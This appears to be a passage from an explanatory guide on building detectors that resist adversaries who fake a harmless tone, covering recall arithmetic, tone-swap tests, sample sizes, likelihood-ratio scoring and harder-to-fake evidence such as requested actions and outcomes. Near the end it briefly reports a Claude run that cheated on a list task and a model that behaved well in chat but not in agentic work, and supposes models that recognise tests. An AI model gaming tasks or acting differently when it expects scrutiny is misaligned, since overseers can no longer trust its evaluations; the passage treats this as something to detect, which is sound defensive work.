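A single recall figure would hide the problem. If a share h of harmful messages sounds hostile, the detector's recall is:

Recall = 20% + 70% × h

Half of the harmful messages in the test are hostile, so the pooled recall is 55%. Against an adversary who is always polite, recall is 20%. The developer could raise the pooled figure to 76% by making 80% of the harmful test messages hostile, without improving the detector.

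A related method measures how much a score changes when only one feature of a text changes. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models score sentences that differed only in the group they named, then calculated the variance of the scores. In their example, a sentence scored 0.88 when it named Black people, 0.69 when it named white people and 0.82 when it named immigrants, a variance of about 0.006. A developer could write one message in several tones and calculate the variance of its scores, much as researchers test reward models with counterfactual pairs.

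Low variance alone doesn't show that a detector is good, because one that gave every message the same score would have zero variance. The correction Ren and colleagues propose also instructs the model to make the scores nearly equal, so low variance afterwards partly shows that the model followed the instruction. Developers therefore need to report how much the act affects the score, as well as how much tone does.

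Reporting all four flag rates also matters because the effect of tone may depend on the kind of message. In a crossed experiment by Kumar and Jaidka, 513 people identified the emotions in literal or sarcastic posts, with or without cues such as emoji and stretched words. The cues helped people understand literal posts but not sarcastic ones, a difference that an average over both kinds would have hidden.

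Several practical details affect whether the test is fair:

- Rewriting a message politely can remove the harm, so people who don't know the detector's verdicts should check that each version still does the same thing.
- Small tests produce misleading gaps. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a detector has a true error rate of 10% for ten groups of 100 messages each, the best and worst groups will still differ by 9.2 points on average. A developer who compares ten tones would face the same problem.
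- To detect one group with an error rate 10 points above a baseline of 10%, they recommend about 200 messages per group. A difference of 5 points needs about 800. Many versions of a few basic messages count for less than that, because they aren't independent.

The crossed test measures only whether attackers can evade the detector by changing their tone, but a real adversary can change other things too. Afterward, developers should also let attackers see the detector's verdicts and rewrite their messages freely, then measure recall on the messages that remain harmful.

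### Adding tone to other evidence

Detectors rarely have to rely on a single cue. If cues are independent of one another among adversaries and among harmless sources, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios can simply be added:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + …

In another invented example, 1% of emails about invoices are fraudulent. A request to use a new account is 20 times as common in fraudulent emails as in genuine ones, and a sender's address that first appeared this week is 15 times as common. An email's score is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the starting odds and of the ratio for each cue. An email with both cues scores −2.00 + 1.30 + 1.18 = 0.48, or odds of about 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance of fraud.

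The developer now adds tone, using the figures for naive adversaries from the earlier example. They sounded non-hostile 40% of the time, compared with 95% for harmless people, so a courteous tone has a likelihood ratio of 0.42 and a logarithm of −0.38. A courteous fraud with both warning signs now scores 0.10, a 56% chance of fraud. If the system holds payments above 70%, adding tone lets this one through.

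The same weights penalise an honest supplier who is angry about a late payment and has changed banks. The new account has a ratio of 20 and the hostile tone a ratio of 12, which together give a 71% chance of fraud, so the system holds the payment. If fraudsters copy the harmless tone perfectly, the correct ratio for tone is 1 for both emails, and the chance of fraud becomes 75% for the courteous email and 17% for the angry one.

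Developers should therefore estimate how much weight to give tone using messages from adversaries who know that tone counts and have had a chance to adapt. Repeated rounds of attack, like those Dinan and colleagues ran, can supply these messages. In their experiment, profanity became rare once people were trying to fool the classifier, so a weight estimated from ordinary offensive messages would have been badly wrong.

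Hostility may deserve a large weight in a harassment detector and none in an invoice fraud detector. If the developer doesn't know how many adversaries have adapted, a cautious rule is to let hostility raise suspicion but never let courtesy lower it. This rule will cause more false alarms about polite, honest people, because their courtesy no longer offsets other suspicious cues.

Adding the log-likelihood ratios of related cues can count the same evidence twice. If two toxicity classifiers respond to the same swear word and each has a likelihood ratio of 12, adding their logarithms multiplies the odds by 144, even though the second classifier may add no information. Estimating a single ratio for each combination of verdicts avoids this but requires more labelled examples.

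### Evidence that costs more to fake

An adversary can disguise their tone more easily than the actions their scheme depends on. A gift-card thief can remove every rude word from an email but can't remove the request for the card numbers. Sabadin and colleagues argue that requests for secrecy, demands for payment and attempts to isolate someone are better targets for detection than vocabulary, partly because they occur in every language. They didn't test such a detector, and they say that no public test sets for grooming, coercion or scams contain the contrasting pairs needed to do so.

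Recognising an action often requires context. In one of their examples, "don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from an unknown adult writing to a 13-year-old or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A detector needs to know who the two people are and what they have said before. The defender therefore has to collect and analyse more private conversation, most of it harmless.

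Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, measured how much context can help. They selected 100 hard-to-interpret messages from Discord chats related to cybercrime, many of them full of slang and coded terms. The table shows how many interpretations matched a reference that an information security expert had reviewed.

| Information available | Three graduate students, average | GPT-OSS-120B |
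|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 2.7 | 37 |
| The 20 messages before and after it | 5.3 | 58 |
| Full channel history, web searches and a language model's help | 62.7 | Not tested |

Nearby messages helped the language model much more than they helped people, who needed the full history and outside sources. The students' score of 62.7 is probably too high, because they also agreed on the reference interpretations after finishing their own. The task was to understand the messages, not to decide whether they were harmful. Including nearby messages also multiplies the amount of text to read by 41. The researchers used only models they could run themselves because the chats were too sensitive to send to an outside company.

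Outcomes can be even harder to fake. Defenders can check whether a supplier confirms the new account, or whether a program works on fresh inputs. The composed Claude run that cheated on the list task would have failed on any list without the expected pattern. But outcomes can arrive too late. A missing payment proves the fraud only after the money has gone, so defenders have to spend time and money on earlier checks, such as phone calls, delayed transfers or tests in an isolated computer environment. Some outcomes, such as whether medical advice was sound, also require an expert's judgment.

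Consistency across contexts can expose an adversary that behaves well only where it expects scrutiny. With the Anthropic model that behaved well in chat but not in agentic tasks, testing both kinds of work revealed more than further conversation would have. The defender has to build realistic tests and run them many times. If a model misbehaves independently in a share p of tasks, the number of runs, n, needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

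n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, that is 299 runs, and someone or something has to check each result. A model that recognises the tests can also behave consistently in all of them. Internal probes might help detect this, but they require access to the model's activations.

Defenders usually can't run these checks on every message, but they can choose which messages to check by the action requested rather than by tone. If they chose by tone in the crossed example, 80% of polite frauds would escape the phone call as well as the filter. A company could instead call the supplier about every request to change bank details, however friendly the email. If it received 50 such requests a day and each call took three minutes, the calls would take two and a half hours of staff time a day.
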